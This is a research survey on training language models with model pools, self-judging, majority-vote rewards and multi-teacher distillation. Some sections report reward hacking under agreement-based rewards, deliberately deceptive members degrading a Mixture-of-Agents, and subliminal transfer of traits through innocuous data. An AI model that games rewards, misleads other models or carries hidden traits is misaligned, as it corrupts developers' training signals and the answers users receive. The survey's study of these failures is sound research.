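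Chat scores can also rise without any gain in ability. In *Dynamic Alignment for Collective Agency*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b grade its own answers on "Collective Agency", an abstract value combining knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. They then trained the model on these grades with reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 judged that the trained model expressed the value better in 87.2% of comparisons, excluding those where its verdict changed with the order of the answers. Scores on tests of instruction following, science and math stayed about the same. The model had learned to write answers that suited the grading standard, and it could have learned to suit almost any other standard in the same way.

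These experiments are the baseline for training with a pool of models. On AlpacaEval 2, an 8-billion-parameter model gained 14 points over four rounds by judging its own answers, more than twice what Gemma gained from one round with its pool.

### Ten models judging each other

Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *SPARTA ALIGNMENT*, argue that a single model is biased towards its own answers and writes answers that are too similar to learn much from. They made a pool of ten by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ten different sets of data. In each round, they took 1,000 prompts and held a duel on each:

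1. They pick one model at random, then an opponent, which is sometimes random and sometimes one with a similar reputation.
2. Both models answer the prompt.
3. The other eight grade both answers out of ten.
4. The answer with the higher weighted average becomes the chosen answer in a preference pair, and the winner's reputation rises while the loser's falls.

At the end of the round, all ten models train on all the pairs with DPO. The process runs for eight rounds.

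The weights are the judges' reputations. If judge $k$ has reputation $R_k$ and gives answer $i$ the grade $s_i^{(k)}$, the answer's overall grade is

$$\bar s_i=\frac{\sum_k R_k\,s_i^{(k)}}{\sum_k R_k}$$

Suppose three judges have reputations of 150, 100 and 50. They score one answer 8, 6 and 5, and another 6, 7 and 7. Two of the three score the second answer higher, but the first has the higher average weighted by reputation, 6.83 to 6.5, because the judge with the highest reputation scored it higher.

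The table compares the best model before training with the best afterwards, along with Self-Rewarding from the same starting point.

| Test | How it is scored | Best before | Self-Rewarding | Sparta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | Gemini 1.5 Flash, out of 10 | 5.36 | 5.56 | 7.12 |
| COM² (commonsense reasoning) | Gemini 1.5 Flash, out of 10 | 5.27 | 5.74 | 6.35 |
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | Known answers | 59.9% | 62.3% | 66.2% |
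| GSM8K | Known answers | 77.8% | 77.7% | 81.3% |
| MATH, hard questions | Known answers | 19.9% | 18.8% | 21.2% |

The Alpaca score rose by about a third, but on hard math the pool gained only 1.3 percentage points, or about 16 of 1,269 questions, which could be chance. The two largest relative gains were on the tests that Gemini scored, and the pool had trained on the preferences of similar judges. As with Collective Agency, part of the improvement may be in style.

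One question in the MedQA data shows how this can happen. It asks which condition a healthy five-day-old boy is most at risk of developing. He was born at term, is fed only breast milk, and has had all the standard treatment. Both answers in one preference pair say iron-deficiency anemia. Rickets is the better answer, because full-term babies have enough iron for several months, while breast milk contains little vitamin D. The other models preferred the wrong answer with the longer explanation, and the researchers treat it as correct in their notes.

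#### What the mixture contributed

Sparta includes a version of the control missing from the Gemma experiment. Jiang and colleagues repeated the training with ten copies of one model and compared them with ten different models. The different models did 18.5% better on average across Alpaca, COM² and MedQA. This is good evidence that mixing helped, although Gemini graded two of the three tests.

The reason mixing helped is less clear. Some of the ten models had been trained on answers from stronger closed models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and ChatGPT (through the conversations in ShareGPT). Training all ten on each other's winning answers could spread what these members had learned from the closed models to the rest. Ten copies of one model could not have benefited this way, because they would all have started with the same training.

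The starting point was also low. FuseChat-3.0 had reported 91.7% on GSM8K for the ordinary Qwen 2.5 7B, while the best of Sparta's fine-tuned versions began at 77.8% and finished at 81.3%. The two projects may have used different prompts, but the fine-tuning had probably made Qwen worse at math. If so, the ten models in the pool, all fine-tuned from Qwen, recovered only part of the ability they had lost.

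The researchers also relied on outside information to pick the best model. Ten models trained for eight rounds produce 80 versions, and the researchers used labelled validation questions to choose one for each test. On GSM8K, the chosen version came from a different model than the one that was best at the start. A pool without labelled questions could use reputation instead, but a model's reputation had an average correlation of only 0.21 with its test performance. Reputation still seems to have been useful for weighting judges, since without reputation updates the final GSM8K score was 76.5%, slightly below the pool's starting score.

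The models became more alike over time. The average distance in meaning between the ten models' answers, measured with embeddings, fell from 0.178 after the first round to 0.142 after the last. For ten answers from a single Self-Rewarding model, the final distance was 0.134, so the pool had lost most of its advantage in variety. However, Gemini's ratings of diversity rose slightly, and test scores were still improving. The researchers conclude that the gains may not continue indefinitely.

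### Learning from joint answers

In *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems*, Feng, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) used a procedure closer to the Gemma experiment. A pool of models works together to answer a set of prompts, each model learns from the joint answers through SFT, and the trained models then work together again. The researchers ran up to three rounds.

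The researchers tried several ways of producing the joint answer. In a debate, each model revises its answer after reading the others', and after three rounds the best model writes a summary. A router sends each prompt to the model likely to answer it best. With closely related models, the researchers could also average the models' next-token probabilities or merge their weights.

If every member learns from the same answers, the group may lose its variety. So the researchers tested a version in which a third of the training answers came from the whole group, a third from the best member and a third from the student itself. This version did 4.67% better than training only on the group's joint answers.

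Across 15 tests, individual models improved by 8.0% on average and the groups by 14.9%. These averages are poor evidence of self-improvement because they include gains by weak members. One pool consisted of three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. With a router, its members' average score on GSM8K rose from 82.4% to 90.4%, roughly the level reported for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct itself. As in Sparta, the models may mostly have recovered abilities they had lost in fine-tuning.

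#### The best member of a general-purpose pool

The other main pool, which is more informative, consisted of the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The researchers reported the best member's scores for one version of the method, which used debate and the mixed training answers.

| Test | Questions | Best member before | Best member after | Additional correct answers |
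|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 956 | 81.69% | 84.26% | About 25 |
| TheoremQA (university-level theorems) | 400 | 32.75% | 35.00% | 9 |
| GPQA-diamond (difficult science questions) | 99 | 30.30% | 32.32% | 2 |

The best member improved on all three tests, which are scored against known answers rather than by a judge. But two more correct answers on GPQA-diamond are very weak evidence of improvement. If the two MATH scores came from independent samples of questions, the standard error of the gain would be about 1.7 points, so the gain of 2.6 points is suggestive at best.

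The training also used help from outside the pool. The researchers used labelled questions to choose which member would summarize the debates and which round to keep. One member, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had been trained on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, so training on its answers could transfer some of the larger model's abilities to the other members. In the experiments with a router, an outside reward model also scored the answers used to train the router to choose where to send each prompt.

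Some of the improvement may also have come from learning to finish answers within the length limit. The models could write at most 512 tokens by default, but the DeepSeek model normally reasons for much longer, so the limit probably cut off many of its answers.

The fine-tuned Qwen pool also seems to have benefited from something other than better teaching, possibly from learning the test's answer format. On MMLU-Redux, a general knowledge test, its members averaged 65.6% before training, while their debates scored only 55.5%. After the rounds of SFT on debate answers, the members averaged 68.2%, even though SFT in the delta learning experiments helped only when the teacher was stronger than the student.

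A model can reach a correct answer through wrong reasoning. One TheoremQA question requires finding how much information can pass through an endless chain of noisy channels, each of which sometimes flips a bit. A trained model correctly answered zero, but its reasoning was that at least one flip becomes certain. This is wrong because two flips cancel out. The information disappears because, after enough channels, a bit is equally likely to arrive flipped or unflipped. A program that checks only the final answer would accept this solution as training data.

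#### Multiagent finetuning

*Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) is an earlier method that trains models together through critique and debate. Its subtitle attributes the improvement to "diverse reasoning chains". Feng and colleagues used this method to produce the joint answers in their own loop. On 125 math problems about tables, the group's score rose from 76.0% to 79.2%, a gain of four questions, and the average member's score rose from 58.9% to 60.8%. In a separate comparison on three tests, their loop did 7.7% better on average than multiagent finetuning, Sparta and ordinary debate. None of these results isolates the effect of diversity, so Sparta's comparison with ten copies of one model is stronger evidence for that effect.

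### Model collapse

Repeated training on model-written text can cause model collapse. Part of the reason is simple sampling. Suppose 1% of good answers to a certain kind of prompt take an unusual approach, and a model writes 100 answers for the next round. The probability that none of them takes this approach is

$$(1-0.01)^{100}\approx0.37$$

If none of the answers used for training takes a rare approach, the next model is less likely to produce it, so the approach can disappear within a few rounds. Common answers replace it, and the model loses rare knowledge and skills first.

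*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to prevent model collapse. One is to keep the original human data and add each round's synthetic data to it, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues found keeps errors from growing without limit. Another is to have a verifier filter the model's answers. Other researchers have edited individual words in synthetic text or removed text that a detector identifies as machine-written.

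But avoiding collapse doesn't guarantee improvement. Luo and colleagues found that an average score can hide losses in particular skills. They estimated how well Llama-3-8B-Instruct had mastered different skills in GSM8K before and after training on accumulated synthetic data. The model got better at some things it already did well, such as problems about money, and worse at some things it did poorly, such as algebra and scheduling. The estimates are rough because a language model decided which skills each question tested, and no expert checked its decisions.

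The KITE method tries to counter this. It identifies the model's weak skills and has the model write new questions that require them, with a higher chance of choosing unusual words. The model then answers each question several times. KITE keeps questions on which the model's plausible answers disagree moderately, since complete agreement suggests there is little to learn and extreme disagreement suggests the question is too hard.

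The table shows the average score on four reasoning tests after five rounds of training. Every version started with the same verified human data, and the versions in the last two columns added synthetic data to it.

| Model | Before training | Human data only | With Self-Instruct data | With KITE data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 71.10 | 71.92 | 71.45 | 72.86 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 59.54 | 60.70 | 60.04 | 61.52 |
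| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.32 | 47.48 | 46.70 | 48.44 |
| Llama 3 8B | 43.45 | 44.55 | 43.90 | 45.23 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.22 | 58.45 | 57.56 | 59.19 |

For all five models, adding Self-Instruct data gave worse results than using the human data alone. KITE's data improved results by only 0.7 to 1.0 points over human data. When training continued for nine rounds with Llama 3.2 3B, its scores kept rising, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Targeting weak skills was essential, because without it Llama 3 8B averaged 43.2, slightly below its starting score.

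KITE isn't self-improvement in this report's sense, because in every version OpenAI's gpt-5-mini checked the answers and put them into a standard form. The researchers acknowledge "an element of distillation". Even with this help, five rounds produced less than three points of improvement. The experiment also tested only single models, so it doesn't show whether a mixed pool would preserve rare skills for longer.

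### When agreement becomes the reward

A model without a verifier can use agreement among its own answers as its reward. It answers each question many times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the majority and 0 otherwise. This works well at first if the majority is usually right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that, as training continues, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

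The penalized training problem behind DPO shows how quickly this can happen over several rounds. Its exact solution multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If $p_t$ is the probability of the majority answer after round $t$, and each round uses the latest model as its reference, then

$$\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

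Suppose a model gives a certain wrong answer 45% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time. With $\beta=1$, the wrong answer's probability rises to 69% after one round, 86% after two and 94% after three. Over the three rounds, the average reward more than doubles while accuracy falls from 40% to about 4%. If the penalty always used the original model as its reference, the wrong answer's probability would stay at 69% after the first round, so updating the reference each round removes a safeguard.

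*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) followed this process over long runs. Early on, training on majority votes matched or beat training on correct answers on three benchmarks. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Changing the settings, such as the number of answers per question, mostly affected when the decline began. Even the most stable runs collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

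In the final stage, a model can solve a problem correctly in its reasoning and still give the wrong answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions. One asks how to prepare a sugar solution, and the other asks for the maximum speed of a wheel. The model's reasoning reached the correct results, 68.4 grams of sugar and a formula for the speed, but it gave 0 as its final answer to both. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed on 0.

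Training on more questions makes this failure more likely. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training was stable with up to 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. The paper attributes this to general habits, such as favouring a particular number, that affect the answers to every problem. On this account, every majority vote strengthens such a habit a little, while only the votes on a particular problem strengthen knowledge about it. The model didn't collapse when the researchers removed the part of the training signal that all problems shared, but it did when they restored that part.

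According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), researchers have not settled how far majority votes can replace correct answers, and some reported gains may come from test questions that were already in a model's training data.

Each of these long runs used a single model. A mixed pool might take longer to fail, because one member's habit wouldn't automatically win a vote among several. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, and Sparta's members became more alike as they trained together. Neither Sparta nor the single-multi loop ran long enough to show whether a pool would eventually fail in the same way. If a pool relied on its own votes, it would be hard to tell when to stop training, because the reward would keep rising after accuracy had started to fall. Even a few hundred questions with known answers could reveal the decline, but those answers would have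 to come from outside the pool.

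## Experiments that measure safety

Most experiments with pools of models measured chat quality, knowledge or math, not safety. The mixture in Mixture-of-Agents Alignment judged safety questions well, but that result doesn't show whether the students trained on its preferences are safe.

*More is Less* (Wang et al.) trained the same student models on preference data from different sources, then tested them with harmful requests.

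### One model's answers or a pool's

The students were six pretrained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The researchers ran SFT on 100,000 examples, half of them from the safety dataset SafeRLHF. They then used 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts to build preference pairs in seven ways, and ran DPO on each set.

The test used 100 harmful requests from a collection called AdvBench. GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). The table gives the share of answers rated 5, so lower is better.

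| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average of six students | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's best, picked by a reward model | Student's worst | 14.3% | 1–29% |
| Best from all 11 models, picked by the reward model | Worst from all 11 | 22.2% | 4–39% |
| Original dataset's, preferred by people | Original dataset's other answer | 25.7% | 4–41% |
| Best from the six students, picked by the reward model | Worst from the six | 28.3% | 3–45% |
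| GPT-4o's | Student's | 53.8% | 30–66% |
| A larger open model's | Student's | 54.8% | 33–69% |
| Original dataset's, preferred by people | Student's | 56.5% | 31–69% |

The 11 models were the six students, GPT-4o and four larger open-weight models. People chose the "human" answers in the last row, but models derived from Alpaca wrote them.

Student models were safest when they learned from their own answers. They were least safe when the researchers simply set an answer from another source as the chosen one, and it made little difference whether that source was GPT-4o, a larger open model or the original dataset. A second experiment with prompts from another safety dataset showed a similar pattern.

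The fourth row is closest to the pools this report covers, because its members were similar in size. Pooling the six students' answers raised the average rate of harmful answers to 28.3%, from 14.3% when using the student's own answers. The same reward model picked the answers in both cases, so a better judge can't explain the difference.

The rate was higher with pooled answers for all six students. For Llama 2 7B it was 39% instead of 10%, but for Llama 3.1 8B only 26% instead of 16%. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the second difference is nearly 6 points, so that difference could be due to chance.

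General benchmarks did not reveal any of this. In separate runs with UltraFeedback prompts, each student's average on five multiple-choice tests varied by at most about two points across the different kinds of data. Some individual scores changed more. When GPT-4o's answers were the chosen ones, Mistral 7B v0.3 scored 37% on MMLU and 50% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. When it trained on the original dataset, it scored 47% on MMLU and 39% on TruthfulQA.

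### Style as a shortcut

Wang and colleagues think the students learned to recognize which model wrote an answer instead of what made it safe. If GPT-4o writes every chosen answer and the student writes every rejected one, the student can lower its DPO loss by favouring GPT-4o's style.

The DPO loss shows why this would stop the student from learning more. A pair's weight in the next update is proportional to $1-\sigma\big(\beta(d_w-d_l)\big)$, where $d_w-d_l$ is how far training has favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one. This factor starts at 0.5. Suppose $d_w-d_l$ rises to 50 just because the student becomes more likely to write in GPT-4o's style, which is a modest change when spread over a few hundred tokens. With $\beta=0.1$, as in the experiment, both the loss and the factor fall to about 0.007. The pair then has almost no further effect on training, even if the student has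 learned nothing about safety from it.

The training curves fit this account. The loss fell almost to zero within the first few steps when the chosen answers came from GPT-4o, but it fell slowly and stayed fairly high when they came from the student itself.

The researchers also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. This classifier adds up weighted features of a text, so it can work only if the difference is simple. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the student's almost perfectly, but often misclassified answers when comparing the student's own best and worst.

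They then compared the classifier's loss with the rate of harmful answers across the students and datasets. Students were safest when the two kinds of answer were moderately easy to separate. Pairs that are very easy to separate probably let the student rely on differences in style, while very hard pairs may differ too little in safety or have contradictory labels.

This is a correlation, and the researchers couldn't identify the feature the students relied on. They tried three changes to the data that paired people's preferred answers with the student's own. The rate of harmful answers was 51% before the changes, 49% after they matched the average lengths of the two kinds of answer, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they kept only pairs that GPT-4 rated as equally relevant to the prompt.

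Bad labels could also explain much of the gap between the top and bottom of the table. In the three worst methods, nobody checked whether the chosen answer was safer than the student's. In SafeRLHF, for example, the preferred answer may just have been the less harmful of two harmful ones. Wang and colleagues describe versions in which the reward model would choose between the student's answer and GPT-4o's or a larger model's. Those versions would help tell the two explanations apart, but the published safety scores don't include them.

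A pool could remove the style cue by always pairing two answers from the same member. FuseChat-3.0 did this for general prompts, but *More is Less* doesn't test it for safety.

### How far the result goes

The best method in *More is Less* used a separate reward model to choose between the student's answers, so it isn't self-improvement. The first version of the paper doesn't name that reward model or explain how it was trained. Reward models usually learn from the preferences of people or other models, so the student probably still learned about safety from an outside source. Constitutional AI relies less on outside help, although people still write its principles.

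The safety test is also narrow because it measures willingness to help more than the harm an answer could cause. GPT-4o gave its worst rating, a 5, to some answers that contained nothing usable. For example, two of the trained models were asked for a script to attack a computer system and only described in general terms what it should do.

A second measure, which checks answers for certain keywords, changes part of the ranking. On that measure, the pool of all 11 models did at least as well as the student's own answers for every student, and the pool of six did better for two. The keyword measure is crude: for one Mistral model, it counted 90% of the answers as harmful, while GPT-4o gave only 4% of them a score of 5. Even so, the disagreement makes the advantage of a student's own answers over pooled ones less certain than it appears in the table. The advantage over the three methods at the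 bottom is more certain, because it holds on both measures for nearly every student.

The published safety scores also leave out the students before DPO, so we can't tell whether pooled answers made the students less safe than before or just helped less than the students' own answers did. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score, so a test of harmless requests would also be useful.

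### A test of joint answers

Feng and colleagues included a safety test, CocoNot, in their 2026 experiments, and the scores went up. CocoNot checks whether a model declines requests it should decline, including ones that are harmful, impossible or based on a false assumption.

In the pool of three fine-tuned Qwen models, training on the router's answers raised the average score from 56.8 to 67.4. When each model also trained on the best member's answers and its own, the average rose slightly less, to 66.6.

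The paper doesn't give the best member's score, but one can work out a limit for it. The three scores had a standard deviation of 5.5 before training, and with three numbers, the highest can be at most $\sqrt2$ standard deviations above the average:

$$56.83+\sqrt2\times5.49\approx64.6$$

After training, even the average was higher than this, so the pool's best score rose by at least 2.8 points.

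This doesn't contradict *More is Less*. Feng and colleagues used SFT, which has no rejected answers, so the models couldn't learn to tell chosen from rejected by style. All three models also came from the same original model and probably wrote alike. As on GSM8K, they may have been recovering something they had lost in fine-tuning. An outside reward model also helped train the router. It's not entirely clear which test was used, because it is called CocoNot in the paper's text but labelled "truthful" in the results table.

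### Unreliable and deceptive members

Pools usually rely on every member trying to give a good answer. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) tested what happens when one member doesn't. Its Mixture-of-Agents had seven places in three layers, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the final answer.

On AlpacaEval 2, Llama scored 38.1% alone and 49.2% with the mixture. When the researchers instructed one member, Llama 3.1 405B, to mislead the others, the score fell to 37.9%, slightly below Llama's score alone. A weaker deceptive model lowered the score less. In another version, the score was 48.3% with no deceptive members, 43.8% with one, 38.1% with two and 24.7% with three. Using a larger model to write the final answer raised scores but didn't reduce the damage from deception.

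Honest mistakes did much less harm than deception in a reading test where the final model couldn't see the passage and had to rely on the other models. With no misleading members, the final model answered 97.4% of questions correctly.

| Misleading members | Given a wrong answer to defend | Also told to argue against the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.4% | 87.8% |
| 3 | 78.6% | 39.2% |
| 6 | 27.2% | 8.2% |

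The mixture was even more vulnerable when each member saw only part of the passage. With Mixtral 8x22B writing the final answer, a single deceptive member lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. Removing a misleading member raised accuracy by 15 to 45 points in every case tested, even though the mixture also lost that member's part of the passage.

The most practical defence converts the members' answers into embeddings, sorts them into two groups and discards the smaller group. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 37.9% to 50.2%, slightly above the mixture's original score, and accuracy on the harder reading test from 44% to 82%. It relies on most members being honest. Like voting, it could discard the right answer when only one specialist has it.

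Wolf and colleagues studied joint answers rather than training data. Mixture-of-Agents Alignment trains a student on joint answers, so the student could learn their errors permanently. But developers have time to check a dataset before they train on it, while a chat system has to answer immediately.

*Among Us* (2026) extends this work to eight ways of combining models, including routing and weight merging. One of them, greedy soup, ranks the models by performance and adds each one only if it improves the result. That should keep out a model that is generally bad, but it could let in one that behaves badly only on prompts outside the test.

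### Traits in unrelated data

A student might also pick up a teacher's traits from data that looks harmless. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model that it loved a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the numbers and trained another copy of the model on them. The student became more likely to name the teacher's favourite animal when asked for its own, an effect they called subliminal learning.

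A harmful trait that spread in this way would be hard to catch, because no single example would look wrong to a judge. But Cloud and colleagues found that the teacher and student generally had to share a base model, meaning the same starting weights, for the trait to spread. The effect is therefore less of a concern for a pool of models from different companies than for a pool made by fine-tuning a single model, like Sparta's ten versions of Qwen.

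Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is also fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small addition to the original weights and leaves those weights unchanged. A number called the rank determines the size of the addition. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights.

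How often the trained model named a wolf also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation. Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct named a wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, it named one in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

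The effect is fragile, but it can be strong. When the researchers used a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, the figure reached 97.9%. By trying higher ranks, they also got the effect with several animals that hadn't worked for Cloud and colleagues. They found it in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

Training all the weights may therefore prevent the problem in open models, but many developers use LoRA to save money. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service fine-tunes models, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether LoRA explains those cases too.

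## What developers of leading open-weight models report

Most of the models trained in the experiments so far had fewer than ten billion parameters, so a stronger teacher was always available. Developers of the largest open-weight models often have no larger open model to learn from, and most providers of closed models forbid them to train on those models' answers. The developers' technical reports mostly describe two substitutes for a stronger teacher: tasks whose answers a program can check, and groups of specialist models made from the same base model.

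### Training a model on its own answers

In 2024, Meta used Llama 3 405B as the teacher for its smaller Llama models. It found that training the 405B model on its own answers to coding problems didn't help and could make it worse.

Meta had the model write a program and tests for it, then ran the code. If the program failed, the model was given the error and revised the program. Meta trained only on attempts that ended in working code. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but correct after revision. Running the code gave the model information it didn't have when it wrote the answer, although a faulty program could still pass a faulty test.

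Nvidia started with a weaker teacher for Nemotron-4 340B, also in 2024. Mixtral 8x7B, an open-weight model from Mistral AI, generated the first round of answers. The student trained on them was better than Mixtral, so Nvidia used it to generate the answers for the next student. Models generated more than 98% of the alignment data, but a reward model trained on human ratings helped to filter the answers. The second student also started from a better pretrained model. As in weak-to-strong generalization, much of the improvement probably came from pretraining.

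Alibaba also trained its 235-billion-parameter flagship, Qwen3 (2025), on reasoning examples written by a smaller, earlier Qwen model, QwQ-32B. It then used reinforcement learning on just under 4,000 problems with checkable answers.

The Allen Institute for AI, whose models are far from the strongest, used other developers' models to train OLMo 3 (2025). QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 wrote many of its SFT answers. For DPO, the institute used the delta learning method of Geng and colleagues, pairing chosen answers from Qwen3 32B with rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. More SFT on the chosen answers alone made the model worse, while DPO on the pairs improved it. However, Qwen3 32B was probably at least as capable as the student, so OLMo 3 doesn't show that delta learning works at this scale without a strong supervisor.

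### Reinforcement learning from checkable answers

Reinforcement learning can improve a model without any example answers. In GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek uses, the model writes a group of answers to one problem. A program gives each answer a reward $r_i$, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The answer's advantage $A_i$ compares its reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

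If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. So the model must already solve a problem occasionally to learn from it, but it doesn't need a teacher that can solve it reliably.

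Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes training a coding agent, a version of the model that edits files and runs commands over many steps, on about 120,000 tasks. Most came from real GitHub issues, where automated tests checked whether the agent had fixed the problem. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test made from such issues, the best specialist trained with reinforcement learning scored 74.2, compared with 67.8 for the general model that Xiaomi later used as the student. On the AIME 2025 math competition, the scores were 93.9 and 89.3.

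The general model matched or beat every specialist on five of the 12 benchmarks, including both parts of Arena-Hard and tests of knowledge and difficult science questions. Reinforcement learning seems to have helped most on tasks where a program could check the result, and least in chat.

Open-ended answers still need a judge. Xiaomi used what it calls an advanced LLM judge to compare answers with written criteria and reference answers. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model grades its own answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its answers and its grading. DeepSeek says this needs only a small set of human annotations. The method resembles Meta-Rewarding, but the human annotations and written criteria give the judge some outside guidance.

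### Combining specialists in one model

A specialist in math may be mediocre at conversation, and users want one model that does both. Many developers now use multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD):

1. They make several copies of a model and train each on a different domain, usually finishing with reinforcement learning.
2. A student, often the model from which they made the specialists, answers prompts from all the domains.
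3. The specialist for each prompt's domain reads the student's answer and gives a probability for every token in it.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

"On-policy" means that the student learns from its own answers. In SFT, it sees only the teacher's text and doesn't learn what to do after making a mistake of its own. In Alibaba's tests for Qwen3, reinforcement learning raised an 8-billion-parameter student's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0 to 67.6. On-policy distillation from a larger Qwen3 model raised it from 55.0 to 74.4 with about a tenth of the computing time.

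Let $k(x)$ be the specialist for prompt $x$, and let $y_{<t}$ be the part of the answer before token $y_t$. The basic loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MOPD}}=\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{k(x)}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

This is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the specialist's. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

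Suppose a student model is solving $3x+6=18$. Its next word is "subtract" with probability 0.5 and "divide" with probability 0.4. The math specialist gives these words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1. If the student writes "subtract", the training signal is $\log(0.8/0.5)=0.47$, which makes the word more likely. If it writes "divide", the signal is $\log(0.1/0.4)=-1.39$, which makes it less likely.

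But dividing first also works, since it gives $x+2=6$. The basic loss discourages it only because the specialist would rarely do it. Xiaomi therefore adds the advantage from checking the final answer:

$$\text{signal}_t=\log\frac{\pi_{k(x)}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\alpha A$$

If this answer is one of two correct answers out of eight and $\alpha$ is 1, the signal for "divide" becomes $-1.39+1.73=0.34$. The student can then keep a good method that its teacher seldom uses, which gives it a way to surpass the teacher.

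Some developers leave out this extra reward term. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes merging twelve specialists without it, giving up the chance to surpass them because the aim was to match them all. *Motif 3* (2026) also omits the reward when combining its seven specialists.

DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teachers, and distillation completely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage used for DeepSeek-V3.2. Beam, another recent model, had two teachers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), one specialized in reasoning and tool use, and the other in helpfulness, safety and conversation.

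Moonshot's earlier model, *Kimi K2* (2025), went through one joint stage of reinforcement learning in real and simulated environments. For its successor, described in *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot trained separate specialists. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* counts nine, one for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of reasoning effort. Diogenes's study notes, also titled *Kimi K3*, give the same number. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that Nemotron-Cascade 2 and KAT-Coder-V2 combine specialists in a similar way.

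### Whether the student beats its teachers

MiMo-V2-Flash beat the best teacher on eight of 12 benchmarks, but mostly by small margins. Its lead on AIME 2025 was 0.2 points, where a single question is worth 3.3. It scored 4.1 points above the best teacher on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts, but 3.9 below on creative writing and 6.3 below on BrowseComp, a test of web research. Across all 12 benchmarks, it averaged 0.2 points below the best teacher for each. That is a good result for one model replacing several, but not clear evidence that it surpassed them. The extra reward may also explain some of the gains.

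Smaller experiments suggest that the basic loss usually isn't enough. *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) tested Qwen3.5 models of three sizes and found that a student taught by several specialists did no better than one taught by only the best specialist. The instruction-following feedback was so strong that the student missed much of what the math specialist could teach. Dividing each domain's feedback by its typical spread raised the average score at every size.

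*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) reports that ordinary MOPD quickly reached the average level of four specialists and then stopped improving. In the paper's own method, the student learns mainly from checked answers, and the specialists are used to decide which parts of each update to strengthen. This student averaged 58.8, compared with 44.7 for the specialists and 47.7 for reinforcement learning on all four tasks together, and beat the relevant specialist on every task. The paper studies weak teachers and stronger students, so some of this lead may come from the student's own ability.

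Fang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-MOPD*, trained a student model that outperformed its specialist teachers without using checked answers during distillation. The teachers were three public 1.5-billion-parameter models that other developers had trained for math, code and logic. Like the student, all three started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

Fang and colleagues trained the student to match the specialists' token probabilities and also their hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes in each layer on the way to its next token. They matched hidden states only in the last three of 28 layers, and phased this out over the first ten updates with each teacher.

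| Test | Student before | Best specialist on that test | Token probabilities only | Latent-MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym (logic) | 24.6 | 52.8 | 51.8 | 52.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 39.9 | 61.8 | 65.4 | 66.3 |
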